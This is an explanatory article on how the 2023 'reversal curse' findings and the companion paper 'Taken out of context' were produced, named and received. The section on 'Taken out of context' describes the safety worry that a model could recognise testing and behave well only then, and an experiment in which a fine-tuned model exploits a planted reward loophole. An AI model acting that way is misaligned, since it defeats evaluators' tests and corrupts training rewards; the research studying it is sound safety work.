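# How the "reversal curse" and related fellowship findings reached machine-learning researchers

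## The 2023 fellowship project and its two papers

The reversal curse is a limitation of large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. A model trained only on "A is B" does not become more likely to produce A when given B. If a model's training text includes "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space", but never states this fact with the description first, the model may correctly answer who Tereshkova was. When asked who the first woman in space was, however, it is no more likely to give her name than a random one. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the effect in *The Reversal Curse* and tested it on auto-regressive language models, the type behind most well-known chatbots, which learn by predicting each next piece of text from the text before it.

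The finding came out of a project on a different question. Three weeks before *The Reversal Curse*, the same researchers and one more colleague had asked in *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) whether a model could pass a test after training on only a description of it. They asked because of an AI safety concern that a future model might learn from its training data how to look harmless when tested. *The Reversal Curse* makes its point without relying on that concern, and it was the paper that machine-learning researchers at large came to know.

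### MATS and the team

MATS is a fellowship that pairs people entering AI safety research with experienced mentors for a research project lasting some months. The name stood for ML Alignment Theory Scholars, "alignment" being the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. MATS advertised its winter 2022–23 round as six weeks of part-time online training followed by two months of full-time research in Berkeley, California, with possible extensions there or in London. Scholars would meet a mentor for an hour or two a week. The MATS page *Asa Cooper Strickland* (the site's spelling) lists Asa Cooper Stickland as a scholar in that round, which it says had 58 scholars and 17 mentors. The programme has grown a good deal since, and MATS counted 446 fellows over four years when it advertised its summer 2026 round.

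The mentor was Owain Evans, then at the University of Oxford. He had already worked on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common human falsehoods. He now runs Truthful AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley. According to MATS (*Owain Evans*), he has mentored more than 30 junior researchers through MATS and other programmes.

MATS lists Lukas Berglund, Meg Tong, Max Kaufmann and Cooper Stickland as fellows or alumni in its entries for both papers (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues; Berglund, Tong and colleagues). Calling either one "a fellowship paper" is fair but incomplete, because Mikita Balesni of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, and Tomasz Korbak of the University of Sussex also co-wrote both. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, contributed only to *Taken out of context*. Tong designed the main tests for that paper, and Evans did most of the writing. Berglund designed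 and ran two of the three reversal experiments.

The team used three outlets. The first was arXiv, a free public server where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. *Taken out of context* appeared there on 1 September 2023 and *The Reversal Curse* later that month. The team also copied the introduction of each paper to LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites where alignment researchers post and criticise work. The post on the reversal result, *LLMs trained on “A is B” fail to learn “B is A”* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023), is dated 23 September. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2024) also appears in the 2024 proceedings of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main peer-reviewed machine-learning conferences.

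### Reasoning in context and out of context

Both papers rely on the distinction between in-context and out-of-context reasoning. In-context reasoning means drawing a conclusion from facts that are all in the prompt, the text a user gives the model. Out-of-context reasoning uses facts that the model learned in training and that do not appear in the prompt. The two are easy to confuse because a chatbot's answer can look the same either way.

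Suppose a user tells a model that a chatbot called Pangolin always answers in German, then asks the model to reply as Pangolin to "What's the weather like today?" If the model replies in German, it has reasoned in context, because the instruction was in the prompt.

The prompt could instead ask only how the AI made by a company called Latent would answer that question, without mentioning Pangolin or German. One training document states that Latent makes Pangolin, and another states that Pangolin answers in German. If the model replies in German, it has combined two facts that it could only have learned in training. Evans's slides, *Out-of-context Reasoning in LLMs*, state explicitly that the model must do this without writing out any intermediate steps.

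The definition of out-of-context reasoning has changed slightly since then. In *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, Evans (2026) defines it more by where the reasoning happens than by where the facts are. His example is the question of who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. If a model immediately answers "Camilo José Cela", Evans counts the reasoning as out-of-context. If it first writes that she was born in 1989, he counts the reasoning as in-context, even though the user supplied neither her birth year nor the winner. The older definition, based on where the facts are, is the relevant one for the 2023 papers.

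### What *Taken out of context* tested

The paper was motivated by concern about situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge that it is a model and its ability to tell whether it is being tested or deployed. Developers run safety tests on a model before releasing it, and the training data includes academic papers and code describing such tests. A model that could connect those descriptions to its own situation might behave well during a test and differently afterwards, and the test would fail without anyone noticing.

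Berglund and colleagues set three conditions for situational awareness: the model has detailed technical knowledge of how people build, test and release models like it, it can recognise which of those stages it is in, and it knows that all this applies to itself. They explain the last condition with a story about Brad Pitt waking up with total amnesia. He reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs a daily medicine for a serious illness, but he does nothing because he does not know that he is Brad Pitt.

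They did not think the models of the day met these conditions, so they instead tested an ingredient, out-of-context reasoning. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Paper on measuring situational awareness in LLMs* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) objected that imitating a described character is not the same as having a sense of self. The authors agreed in their replies and added that they had kept situational awareness in the title because it was the whole motivation for the project, though they expected this to confuse people who only skimmed.

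For the experiments, the researchers invented seven chatbots, each with a task. Pangolin answers in German, Aardvark gives a country's international calling code, Raccoon gives the antonym of an adjective, and Quokka replies "I am helpful, harmless, and honest" to every question. The researchers then fine-tuned language models, which means training already trained models further on a smaller, chosen dataset. This dataset described the chatbots but contained no examples of any of them doing its task. Finally, the researchers asked the models 100 questions per chatbot and counted how often they answered as that chatbot would.

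The basic version of this failed. GPT-3-175B, the largest model in OpenAI's GPT-3 family, scored at most 6% after training on 300 copies of each description. It had scored 2% before fine-tuning, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise in the automatic grading. Accuracy rose to 17% when they had ChatGPT rephrase each description in 300 different ways ("Want German? Talk to Pangolin"). They also tried adding worked examples for three other chatbots that were not in the test, which raised the score to as much as 42% with the best prompt. With both kinds of help, larger models did better than smaller ones.

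Results varied widely around these averages. In one breakdown by task, GPT-3-175B was right every time as Quokka, 70% of the time on antonyms and 60% of the time on calling codes. It scored zero as Pangolin, the chatbot that serves as the paper's running example. The best score on the harder version, in which the model has to combine two documents as in the Latent example, was 9%, from a 13-billion-parameter model in Meta's Llama-1 family. The authors still counted this as out-of-context reasoning, because the GPT-3 models answered in German most of the time with one particular prompt, and the authors saw no other explanation for that.

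A further experiment comes closest to the safety worry. Here the researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards whatever earns more. The prompt asked in English for a film review. The reward for a reply *y* was

R(y) = sentiment(y) + 10 · is_german(y)

where the sentiment score runs from 0 to 1 and the other term is 1 for a reply in German and 0 otherwise. In other words, a cheerful review earned up to one point and a German one earned ten, and the prompt gave no hint of this. A small Llama-1 model that had trained on the descriptions of Pangolin found the loophole quickly. After 500 training steps it answered in German 88% of the time and averaged a reward of 9.16. The control model had the same training data minus the Pangolin descriptions. It never found the loophole and stayed at about 0.95.

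The effect is real and large, but the authors built the loophole themselves and put the hint in the training data. They say that a score near 100% on their chatbot tests would not mean that a model had a dangerous form of situational awareness.

### How the reversal result turned up

Nobody on the team knew why rewording made the difference between failure and partial success. *Taken out of context* discusses the question in a list of limitations near the end. The reversal effect first appears in the same list, as something the team had noticed along the way. After fine-tuning on "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014", a model did not produce his name when the prompt was "The mayor of Icardsville in 2014 was called". Berglund and colleagues took this as a reason to shuffle the order of items in training data. They already called the effect the "Curse of Reversal" and cited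 a manuscript in preparation.

*The Reversal Curse* credits Balesni and Cooper Stickland with noticing the effect in its list of contributions. In the comments under Berglund, Tong and colleagues, *LLMs trained on “A is B” fail to learn “B is A”*, one of the authors wrote that some of the rewordings most likely put the facts in the opposite order, but that this alone was probably not enough to explain why rewording had worked.

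### The two fine-tuning experiments

*The Reversal Curse* contains three experiments. Two use fine-tuning, so the researchers knew exactly which facts the model had seen and in which order. All the figures below describe models available in 2023 (GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-1), not current systems. Evans now describes the 2023 papers as work on weaker models.

In Experiment 1, Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 invent people and descriptions of them, such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time". Because the people were fictional, no model could have been trained on facts about them before. The researchers sorted the facts into three groups of 30. The first group always put the name before the description, the second always put the description first, and the third gave each fact in both orders, in separate documents. The third group, used only for training, was meant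 to show the model that facts can be reversed. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings per order, because rewording had helped with the chatbots.

They then prompted the model in both directions, with wordings it had not seen. When the prompt followed the order of the training data, GPT-3-175B gave the right name 96.7% of the time for facts with the description first, and the right description 50.0% of the time for facts with the name first. The second figure is lower partly because answers had to match exactly, which is harder with a long description than with a name. In the reverse direction, the scores were 0.1% and 0.0%, respectively.

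A model could score zero and still have learned to favour the right name slightly, without ever ranking it first, so the authors also compared probabilities. Let *d* be a description, *n* the name that belongs to it and *nᵣ* a random name from the same dataset. If the model had learned anything about the reverse direction, P(*n* | *d*) should on average be higher than P(*nᵣ* | *d*). They tested four sizes of GPT-3 with three training runs each and found no statistically significant difference in any of the twelve runs. In eleven of them, the correct name was slightly less likely than the random one. This comparison is the strongest evidence in the paper because it leaves little room for the possibility that the model knew the reversed fact and merely failed to say it.

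The authors tried to remove the effect by varying the training settings, switching to a Llama-1 model, enlarging the dataset to 40,000 documents and using a different method of fine-tuning. "Nothing helps", they write. The models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt, but not when they had learned it through fine-tuning. When GPT-3 was given "A is B" in the prompt and had to complete the reverse, nearly every model size scored 100%, and the smallest scored 96.67% in one direction.

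Experiment 3 tests the same idea with instructions instead of biographical facts. The researchers trained one set of models on instructions like "Answer this question with this answer" and the other on instructions like "Answer with this answer when you see this question". Only the order differed. Each dataset had 1,100 question-answer pairs. For 1,000 of them, the training data also included the question followed by its answer, as an example of what to do. The researchers tested the models on the remaining 100. Llama-1 models scored above 80% when the instruction put the question first and below 7% when it put the answer first. The few correct answers in the second case were probably luck, because a model that gives an answer from its training that roughly suits the question will sometimes be right.

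"The Reversal Curse" only sketches a possible cause. Training on "A is B" adjusts the model to predict B better after it sees A. This may add information about B to the model's internal representation of A. The adjustment doesn't take into account whether the model will later have to predict A from B, so there is no pressure to change the representation of B in the same way.

Both experiments used small artificial datasets and models that had already finished their main training, so the effect could have been peculiar to fine-tuning. Two other groups found it using different methods at about the same time. Roger Grosse and colleagues estimated how much individual training documents influenced the outputs of models of up to 52 billion parameters, and found that documents with the facts in the opposite order had far less influence. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models from scratch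 on synthetic data and saw the same complete failure. Evans now credits both groups as co-discoverers.

### The celebrities and their parents

The most quoted numbers come from Experiment 2, which involved no fine-tuning. GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but failed when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. According to the abstract of *The Reversal Curse*, GPT-4 answers questions like the first correctly 79% of the time and questions like the second 33% of the time. The two percentages are not scores on the same set of questions, though most readers will take them that way.

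Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb. It correctly named a parent 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 pairs of parent and child. The researchers do not state how many questions they asked, but 1,000 celebrities can only yield that many pairs if they asked about mothers and fathers separately. That would make 2,000 questions, and 1,573 is 79% of 2,000.

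They then asked the reverse question about only the 1,573 pairs for which GPT-4 had named the parent. Since a parent may have several children, they gave GPT-4 the prompt "Name a child of", followed by the parent's name, ten times and counted a success if the celebrity came up at least once. By this generous rule, GPT-4 succeeded for 33% of the pairs, or about 520. Elsewhere in the paper they report a score of 28% for GPT-4 on the same question, which is probably the average over single tries, the measure they used for GPT-3.5.

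The 79% is a share of all the questions about parents, while the 33% is a share of only the pairs GPT-4 had answered correctly. Its forward score on those pairs is therefore 100% by construction, as the authors note. The like-for-like gap is 100% against 33%, which is wider than the one people quote but less meaningful, because the selection guaranteed the 100%. Nobody asked GPT-4 the reverse question about the parents it had missed, so the experiment gives no reverse score for the full list.

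Other factors may also have lowered GPT-4's score. OpenAI may have trained it to avoid giving out information about private individuals, which celebrities' mothers often are. The prompt also instructed it to answer "I don't know" when it did not know, and the authors warn that a slightly different prompt might have raised the score. To address the privacy problem, they ran the test on Llama-1 models that had not been trained to withhold such information. All of them were much better at naming the parent than the child, so GPT-4's reticence cannot fully explain the result.

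The experiment cannot show how much of the gap comes from the reversal curse itself. The authors explain the gap by saying that the web has many sentences that name Tom Cruise before his mother, and few that name her first. But they did not know what was in GPT-4's training data, so they could not check whether a given fact appeared there in one order, in both, or mostly on pages that mention the mother's name only in passing. They call their conclusions from this experiment "somewhat tentative" and say that it is not a direct test of the reversal curse.

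## How the name "reversal curse" works

The effect was named before the paper about it came out. *Taken out of context*, by Berglund and colleagues, already uses the phrase "Curse of Reversal", and its reference list gives the later manuscript's working title as of August 2023, "The curse of reversal: Llms trained on a=b, fail to infer b=a". A reader of the Alignment Forum post on *Taken out of context* repeated the phrase and compared the effect with ROME, a method for editing single facts inside a model, whose edits also work in only one direction. The author who replied saw a link with model-editing research in general and said that "the Reversal Curse paper" would be out soon.

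The two words had already changed places. Two other things changed between the working title and the published one, *The Reversal Curse: LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"*. "Infer" became "learn", and the equation became an English sentence. The second change matters more. If a = b, then a and b are the same thing, so b = a. The English word "is" only sometimes means this, and much of the later argument about the paper was about that word.

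### The label, the sentence and the definition

The first half of the published title, "The Reversal Curse", is easy to repeat but means little to someone who has not heard of the effect. The second half is a full sentence that states the result, so someone who reads only the title learns what the researchers trained the models on and what went wrong. The title of the earlier paper, *Taken out of context: On measuring situational awareness in LLMs*, also has two halves, but the first is a pun and the second names a topic, so readers cannot tell from it how the models performed.

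The sentence is still looser than the definition that Berglund and colleagues put in a footnote, which uses the comparison of probabilities from Experiment 1. After training on "*n* is *d*", with *n* a name and *d* its description,

P(*n* | *d*) is no higher than P(*nᵣ* | *d*)

where *nᵣ* is a random name. This is a stronger claim than "the model gets the reversed question wrong".

It is also a different claim from the one in the abstract, which calls the effect a "basic failure of logical deduction". Berglund and colleagues qualify this in their introduction. A language model learns to predict what people would write, which is not always what is true, so it might have worked out that B is A and still not write it when prompted. They therefore offer a second description of the failure that needs no logic. People vary the order of their sentences, so in ordinary text a document with "*n* is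 *d*" makes it more likely that "*d* is *n*" turns up as well. In symbols, if "*n* is *d*" appears in the training distribution D, then

P_D(*d* is *n*) > P_D(*d′* is *n′*)

where *d′* and *n′* are a description and a name from the same data, paired at random. A good learner would notice this regularity and raise the probability of the reversed sentence. The models did not. This version holds up better than the one about deduction, because it only requires that the model pick up a pattern in its data, which is what training is supposed to achieve.

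The title omits two restrictions on the claim. The claim covers only auto-regressive models built on the transformer, the standard design for chatbots, and not "LLMs" in general. It also covers only facts learned in training, since the same models easily reverse a fact when it is in the prompt.

### The trouble with "is"

Several people who commented on the LessWrong post by Berglund, Tong and colleagues focused on the word "is". One wrote that "the apple is red" does not become "red is the apple", and that equivalence is probably not even the most common meaning of "is". Another checked their own last ten tweets containing "A is B" and counted ten different meanings. A model that treated every "is" as reversible would often be wrong, since a white horse is a horse but a horse is not necessarily a white horse, so perhaps it was correct for the models not to reverse the statements.

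This problem affects the experiments less than the title. In Experiment 1, each description was meant to pick out exactly one person, such as the director of a particular film, so "is" means identity there. The commenter who gave the apple example read the description of the experiment and was not satisfied. The commenter argued that people reverse such sentences correctly because they know what a composer or a chancellor is, not because they apply a general rule about "A is B". For example, someone who hears "mighty is the king of the elves" should not answer "mighty" when asked who the king is. On this view, the models lack detailed knowledge of many kinds of fact.

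One author answered a similar objection from someone else by arguing that uncertainty about the meaning of "is" would explain a small rise in the probability of the right name, but not the absence of any rise. This seems right, but it doesn't address a subtler point from the commenter with the apple, that never seeing the reversed sentence is some evidence against it. A model that has read thirty versions of a fact, all with the name first, might reasonably conclude that this fact comes name first. The experiment's third group of facts partly answers this, because those facts appeared in both orders and gave the model a reason to expect reversals.

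The formula "A is B" is also too narrow. An author noted in the same comments that "A mothered B" cannot be reversed, but a model that has read it should still connect B with A, because sentences such as "B knows A" or "B is related to A" have become more likely. The paper's results suggest that the models do not do even this. The celebrity test does not quite fit the formula either. The strict reversal of "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" is "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother". The researchers instead asked GPT-4 for her son, which changes the relation from mother to son as well as reversing the order of the names, and a mother may have more than one son.

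Later researchers kept the name "reversal curse" without the original "A is B" formula. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) describe the effect as a failure to get from "A has a feature B" to "B is a feature of A". They also illustrate it with the American national anthem. In March 2024, GPT-4 could give the line that follows "Gave proof through the night that our flag was still there", which is "O say does that star-spangled banner yet wave". When asked which line comes before "O say does that star-spangled banner yet wave", however, it gave the one about the rockets. Because this example involves no "is" and no identity, "reversal" has turned out to be the most accurate word in the original title.

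### The trouble with "curse"

Machine learning already had a well-known "curse of dimensionality", an old name for the way many problems rapidly become harder as the number of variables grows. That difficulty comes from the mathematics of the problem, so a better program can't remove it. A reader who knows the older term may well expect the "reversal curse" to be equally permanent.

Berglund and colleagues did not claim that the reversal curse is permanent. They wrote that they had set out to prove a negative, and that their experiments could always have missed a setting in which models avoid the effect. In a footnote, they allow that a model could avoid it by storing its information about A and B symmetrically. Golovneva and colleagues have since removed the effect in some tests by changing the training data.

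The word may also lead people to think that the effect is common in use. In the LessWrong comments, one of the authors called it "likely not a big deal in practice", since training data gives many facts in both directions, and took the fact that nobody had noticed it before as a sign that it did little harm. People have trouble with reversal too. The paper points out that they recite the alphabet more slowly backwards than forwards, and cites psychological studies that found backward recall harder. However, the authors knew of no human effect as stark as the one they had found, and they left open whether the two are related.

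### What would count as a counterexample

In the LessWrong thread, readers proposed several ways to get rid of the effect. The simplest was to reverse some of the text before training, so that the model also trains on text with B before A. One author agreed that this would probably work but said it would not be a counterexample. The author defined the reversal curse as models' inability to infer B → A from training on examples of the form A → B. A counterexample would have to be a model that infers B → A without having trained on any document in which B precedes A.

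That rules out many apparent refutations. A model trained on reversed text doesn't count, because it has seen B first, and neither does a model trained on added reworded documents that put the description before the name. Models such as BERT fill in gaps using the words on both sides, so they learn to predict A from B as well as B from A, and the authors expected them not to show the effect.

The term "reversal curse" also excludes prompting tricks. A commenter found that GPT-4 usually named Tom Cruise if the user first told it to list famous people and their mothers. But by then, GPT-4 had written the fact into the conversation in the forward direction and only had to read it backwards, which is in-context reasoning.

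The definition does not specify whether a pronoun counts as an appearance of A. One commenter suggested training on longer passages, in which a sentence naming Daphne Barrington as the director of a film is followed directly by one that begins with "She" and describes her other work. An author replied that the curse does not apply to such a text because it contains both orders. The commenter pointed out that the word after the film title is only "she".

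The condition that narrows the claim was there from the start, though it could look like a later concession to critics. *Taken out of context* already states in a footnote that the claim assumes a model trained on a = b and not on b = a. The drawback of this narrow definition is that the reversal curse can remain true while developers work around it by editing their data and users never encounter it. Another commenter expected reversed text to work but said that it was "side-stepping the problem" people found interesting.

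A blog post discussed in the thread raised a different sort of challenge. Its author had trained GPT-3.5 on an invented fact about Tom Cruise and reported that the model could then supply the name when given the description. The same procedure failed for Uriah Hawthorne, one of the paper's invented people. One of the paper's authors replied that the training might simply have made the model say "Tom Cruise" more often, whatever the question.

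This exposes a gap in the footnote's formula. If a model has trained on one name only, it will probably give that name a higher probability than a random one after any prompt, so P(*n* | *d*) will be higher than P(*nᵣ* | *d*) even if the model has not linked the name to the description. The comparison works in Experiment 1 because the random name comes from the same dataset, so the model has had comparable training on both. For the Tom Cruise case, a better test would be whether P(Tom Cruise | *d*) is higher than P(Tom Cruise | *d′*), where *d′* is a similar description that belongs to nobody in the training data. The blog post's result, from one name and one model, does not settle that.

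### Other names for the same effect

Neither of the other two groups that found the effect in 2023 called it a curse. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) reported it slightly earlier, in August, in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. They call it "a surprising limitation" in the abstract and discuss it under the heading "Sensitivity to Word Ordering". It is one of many findings in a very long paper, which also covers memorisation, role-playing and how models of different sizes generalise.

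Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, called the reversal curse "inverse search" or "inverse knowledge search". They invented biographies of 100,000 people, each beginning with the person's name, and trained models on all of them. They also trained the models on questions and answers about half the people, so the models could learn what kind of question to expect. Then they gave the models details of people in the other half and asked for their names. The paper reached arXiv on 25 September 2023, within days of *The Reversal Curse*. In a footnote to the second version, Allen-Zhu and Li note that a concurrent study found similar results and called them the "reversal curse".

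| Work | Name for the effect | Measure | Result when the order is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | Sensitivity to word ordering | Estimated influence of a training document on an output | Close to zero |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Inverse search | Share of correct answers | Virtually 0% |
| Berglund and colleagues | Reversal curse | Probability of the right name against a random one | No detectable difference |

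"Inverse search" is in some ways a better term than "reversal curse" because it names a task rather than a failure, so it will still make sense if somebody builds a model that does the task well. Allen-Zhu and Li used the plainer term but made the bolder claim. They concluded that models cannot do inverse search, whatever the training method, data or model size, unless the data already contains the facts in reverse. They suggested that the limitation may be inherent to generative language models.

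The catchier term still caught on, and researchers now had to use the Berglund team's phrase if they wanted readers to find their papers. Even Allen-Zhu adopted it. He co-wrote *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* with Golovneva and colleagues, which uses "Reversal Curse" in its title and abstract but credits the discovery to Allen-Zhu and Li as well as to Berglund's team. In 2024, Hanlin Zhu and colleagues also used the term in the title of *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*. Their abstract introduces the problem as "inverse search" and then explains that it is known as the "reversal curse".

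Once the name was established, researchers also played on the word "curse". A later comment under the LessWrong post lists five follow-up papers, all with "Reversal Curse" in their titles, where models "succumb" to the curse or researchers "untie", "mitigate" or "nurse" it. The list doesn't show how many researchers used the term, because the commenter was looking for work on the reversal curse and would have found the papers that called it that. It does show how easily researchers could use the name to present the finding as a problem to solve, which would be harder with a phrase like "sensitivity to word ordering".

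Grosse and colleagues reported the effect first, so being first cannot explain the outcome. Besides naming the effect, Berglund's team gave it a paper of its own, while the other two groups reported it as one result among several, under titles that do not mention it. How much the name and the separate paper each contributed to the outcome is a guess.

### Whether titles bring citations

Studies of other fields help only a little. In *The advantage of short paper titles* (2015), Adrian Letchford, Helen Susannah Moat and Tobias Preis analysed 140,000 papers and found that journals whose papers have shorter titles receive more citations per paper. But length doesn't help explain this case, because the full titles of the two Berglund papers, the Grosse paper and the Allen-Zhu and Li paper are all between 60 and 69 characters long, counting spaces and punctuation.

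A smaller study fits better. In *Articles with short titles describing the results are cited more often* (2012), Carlos Paiva and colleagues examined 423 biomedical articles and found that those with titles describing results were cited more often than those with titles describing methods. "Fail to learn" describes a result, while "with influence functions" describes a method. They also found fewer citations for titles with a colon, which should have counted against *The Reversal Curse*, since its full title has one.

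The best evidence on humour comes from ecology and evolution. In *If this title is funny, will you cite me?* (2022), Stephen Heard, Chloe Cull and Easton White had volunteers rate how funny the titles of 2,439 papers were. Papers with funnier titles had fewer citations. But scientists also cited their own funny-titled papers less, which suggests that they save jokes for work they consider minor. After the researchers corrected for this, papers with funnier titles had more citations.

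All three studies are correlational, and good papers may tend to have good titles. None of the studies tests the effect of giving other researchers a noun for something they want to talk about, which seems to be the most distinctive feature of "reversal curse".

### Warnings against suggestive names

Computer scientists have complained about suggestive names for half a century. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), Drew McDermott attacked "wishful mnemonics", his term for naming parts of a program after the abilities the programmer hopes they have. A researcher who calls the main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what he was supposed to show. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood something.

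Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt updated the complaint in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018). They object to "suggestive definitions", technical terms whose everyday meanings imply claims that nobody has argued for. Their examples include researchers' use of words like "curiosity" and "fear" to describe techniques.

Most such terms make the machine sound more capable, and "curse" does the opposite, but McDermott's test works on it too. Renaming the effect G0034 leaves the formula, the experiments and the near-zero scores unchanged, and removes only the hint of permanence, which came from the word itself. "Situational awareness" does worse on the test, because the experiments in *Taken out of context* measured only an ingredient of it, as the paper states.

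In a comment on the post by Berglund and colleagues about the reversal result, one reader asked for more careful language. People say that a model "read its corpus", the reader wrote, as if it remembered the text the way a person would. A person who had read and remembered that Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany could say who the ninth Chancellor was. The reader recommended saying that the model "was updated on the training corpus", which is clumsier but does not lead anyone to expect the model to answer that question.

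## The social-media thread and what readers made of it

Evans announced *The Reversal Curse* on 22 September 2023 in a thread on X (formerly Twitter), a series of short posts that readers could share individually. A day later, Berglund and colleagues published a LessWrong post that linked to the thread for its "lots of discussion". Evans routinely announced papers this way, and his homepage has links marked "Tweets" and "blog" beside each recent paper.

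### The thread, post by post

The first post has 42 words and a picture. In it, Evans asked whether a language model trained on "A is B" generalises to "B is A". For example, can a model trained only on "George Washington was the first US president" answer "Who was the first US president?" He wrote that the new paper shows it cannot.

Someone who read nothing else would know the researchers' question and finding, provided they noticed the word "only". The chatbots of 2023 could easily name the first US president because the web gives that fact many times in both orders. Evans was describing an imaginary model that had seen it in only one order. A reader who missed this could ask ChatGPT the question, get the right answer and decide that the paper was wrong.

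The post also leaves out which models the team tested, that the facts in the main experiment were invented, and that the same models can reverse a fact when it appears in the prompt. The link to the paper came further down the thread, and at the time X showed logged-out visitors only the post they had clicked on. One person complained on a discussion forum about seeing only 42 words and a picture, with no explanation.

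The later posts gave the evidence. The team had fine-tuned GPT-3 and Llama-1 on made-up facts stated in one direction, and when tested in the other direction the models got "~0% accuracy", which is a fair rounding. But a model that had learned nothing would also score zero, so the figure means little without the much higher scores in the trained direction.

Evans then made a stronger claim about probabilities. He wrote, in a passage quoted in The Decoder's *Language models know Tom Cruise's mother, but not her son*, that the models "completely fail to meta-learn this pattern". Meta-learning here means noticing, across many documents, that a fact stated in one order tends to turn up in the other order too. He added that the models' log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities they gave to the right answers) had not changed. There was also no improvement between models with 350 million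 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and models with 175 billion. Readers who got this far learned that the larger models were not even getting closer to the right answers, which the accuracy figure could not show.

Evans also gave an example from GPT-4, a model that people actually used. It concerned Tom Cruise's mother, and the authors later admitted that it was a bad choice. He noted that people, too, find it harder to recite the alphabet backwards, and wrote, "Research (and introspection) suggests it's harder to retrieve information in reverse order."

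Models can reverse a fact that appears in the prompt, but none of the posts that The Decoder quoted mentions this. The paper's introduction mentions it, as did Evans in a private message to one of the people who covered the paper, but the abstract as it stood that week did not. Someone could therefore read the first post and then the abstract carefully and still not know about the one condition under which the models succeed.

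### From the paper to the newsletters

The examples that writers repeated suggest whether they worked from the abstract or the thread. The abstract at that time used the sentence "Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany", and only the thread used George Washington. The linguistics blog Language Log reproduced the abstract, with Scholz, when it covered the paper on 27 September. *LLM suffer from the Reversal Curse*, an item in the AI newsletter Ben's Bites, opens with George Washington and repeats Evans's question almost word for word, so its writer had evidently worked from the thread.

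One claim changed considerably before it reached that newsletter. In the abstract, Berglund and colleagues call the effect "a basic failure of logical deduction". In the introduction, they place this failure "in the LLM's training process" and add that it is not explained by the model failing to understand deduction, because GPT-4 can infer "B is A" perfectly well when "A is B" is in its prompt. The writer at Ben's Bites left out both the reference to training and the exception for facts in the prompt, then asked how anyone can trust models on complex issues "if they fail at simple logical deduction". This turned a failure in how models learn facts into a failure in how they think about any question, which the experiments did not test.

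The same short item calls the result a serious failure in models "that claim to be a reasoning engine", a phrase with no counterpart in the paper's abstract or introduction. It also summarizes the finding as "LLMs cannot reverse causal statements they are trained on", but a statement like "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" identifies a person and isn't causal. Reversing a real causal statement, such as turning "rain makes streets wet" into "wet streets make rain", is usually a mistake, so a model would usually be right to refuse.

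Ben's Bites reports that GPT-4 scored 79% forwards and 33% in reverse "on 1,500 real-world examples", but only the 33% comes from those examples.

The Decoder's reporter did better and included the point about facts in the prompt, but one number in the article looks wrong. The reporter wrote that the researchers found 519 facts about famous people that the model could reproduce in only one direction. There were 1,573 pairs, and 33% of 1,573 is 519. If the figure comes from that calculation, 519 is the number of pairs GPT-4 could reverse, and the number it could not is about 1,054. Someone on the research team or at the news site may have swapped the successes for the failures.

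The reporter also tried the Tom Cruise question on GPT-4 and "got the described failure", but later writes that GPT-4 had declined to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son out of respect for the "privacy of non-public persons". If this was the same attempt, it does not show the reversal curse, since a model able to name him could have refused in the same words. The reporter then asked GPT-4 why it had failed and printed its reply, that it "might not immediately associate the name with Tom Cruise's mother", as "a good explanation". The reply is plausible, but a language model's account of its own workings is a guess put together from text about language models, and it adds nothing to the researchers' measurements.

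Both outlets also passed on a comment by Andrej Karpathy, then at OpenAI and previously head of AI at Tesla. He had found language models' knowledge more "patchy" than people would expect. He said a model learns a fact in the direction in which it was presented and may not be able to use it in others. He called this a "weird partial generalization" and considered the reversal curse, a name he liked, a special case of it. His comment widened the claim, suggesting that direction is only one of many ways a model's knowledge might depend on how a question is put. He offered the comment as an impression and said he still lacked a good intuition for it.

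According to Ben's Bites, Karpathy wrote about the direction of "the context window of that occurrence". A context window is the text that a model can take in at once, and "that occurrence" means the passage in the training data where the fact appeared. The Decoder paraphrased this as saying that the models could generalise "in one direction within the context window". Most people would take that to be about the prompt and conclude that a model cannot reverse a fact it has just been given. Berglund and colleagues found the opposite, as the same article had explained a few paragraphs earlier.

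### The result as an argument for symbols

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a critic of neural networks since the 1990s, wrote in his newsletter that he was "wowed" by the paper and wished he had thought to write it. When he told Evans that he would cover it, Evans replied that he was "excited to get more eyes on this result". Evans added that some people had been very surprised and had thought that models couldn't have such a basic limitation.

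Marcus saw in the paper an argument he had been making for 25 years. In 1998, he had found that the neural networks of the day had great difficulty generalising identity, and few people believed him. One peer reviewer accused him of a "terrorist attack on connectionism", the older name for research on neural networks. In his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he traced the difficulty to a lack of variables, which are placeholders that anything can fill. A program with variables can store the rule "if *y* is *x*'s mother, then *x* is *y*'s child" and apply it to any two new names. Marcus argued that a system without variables has to learn from examples, and no training set can cover every case that comes up in the world.

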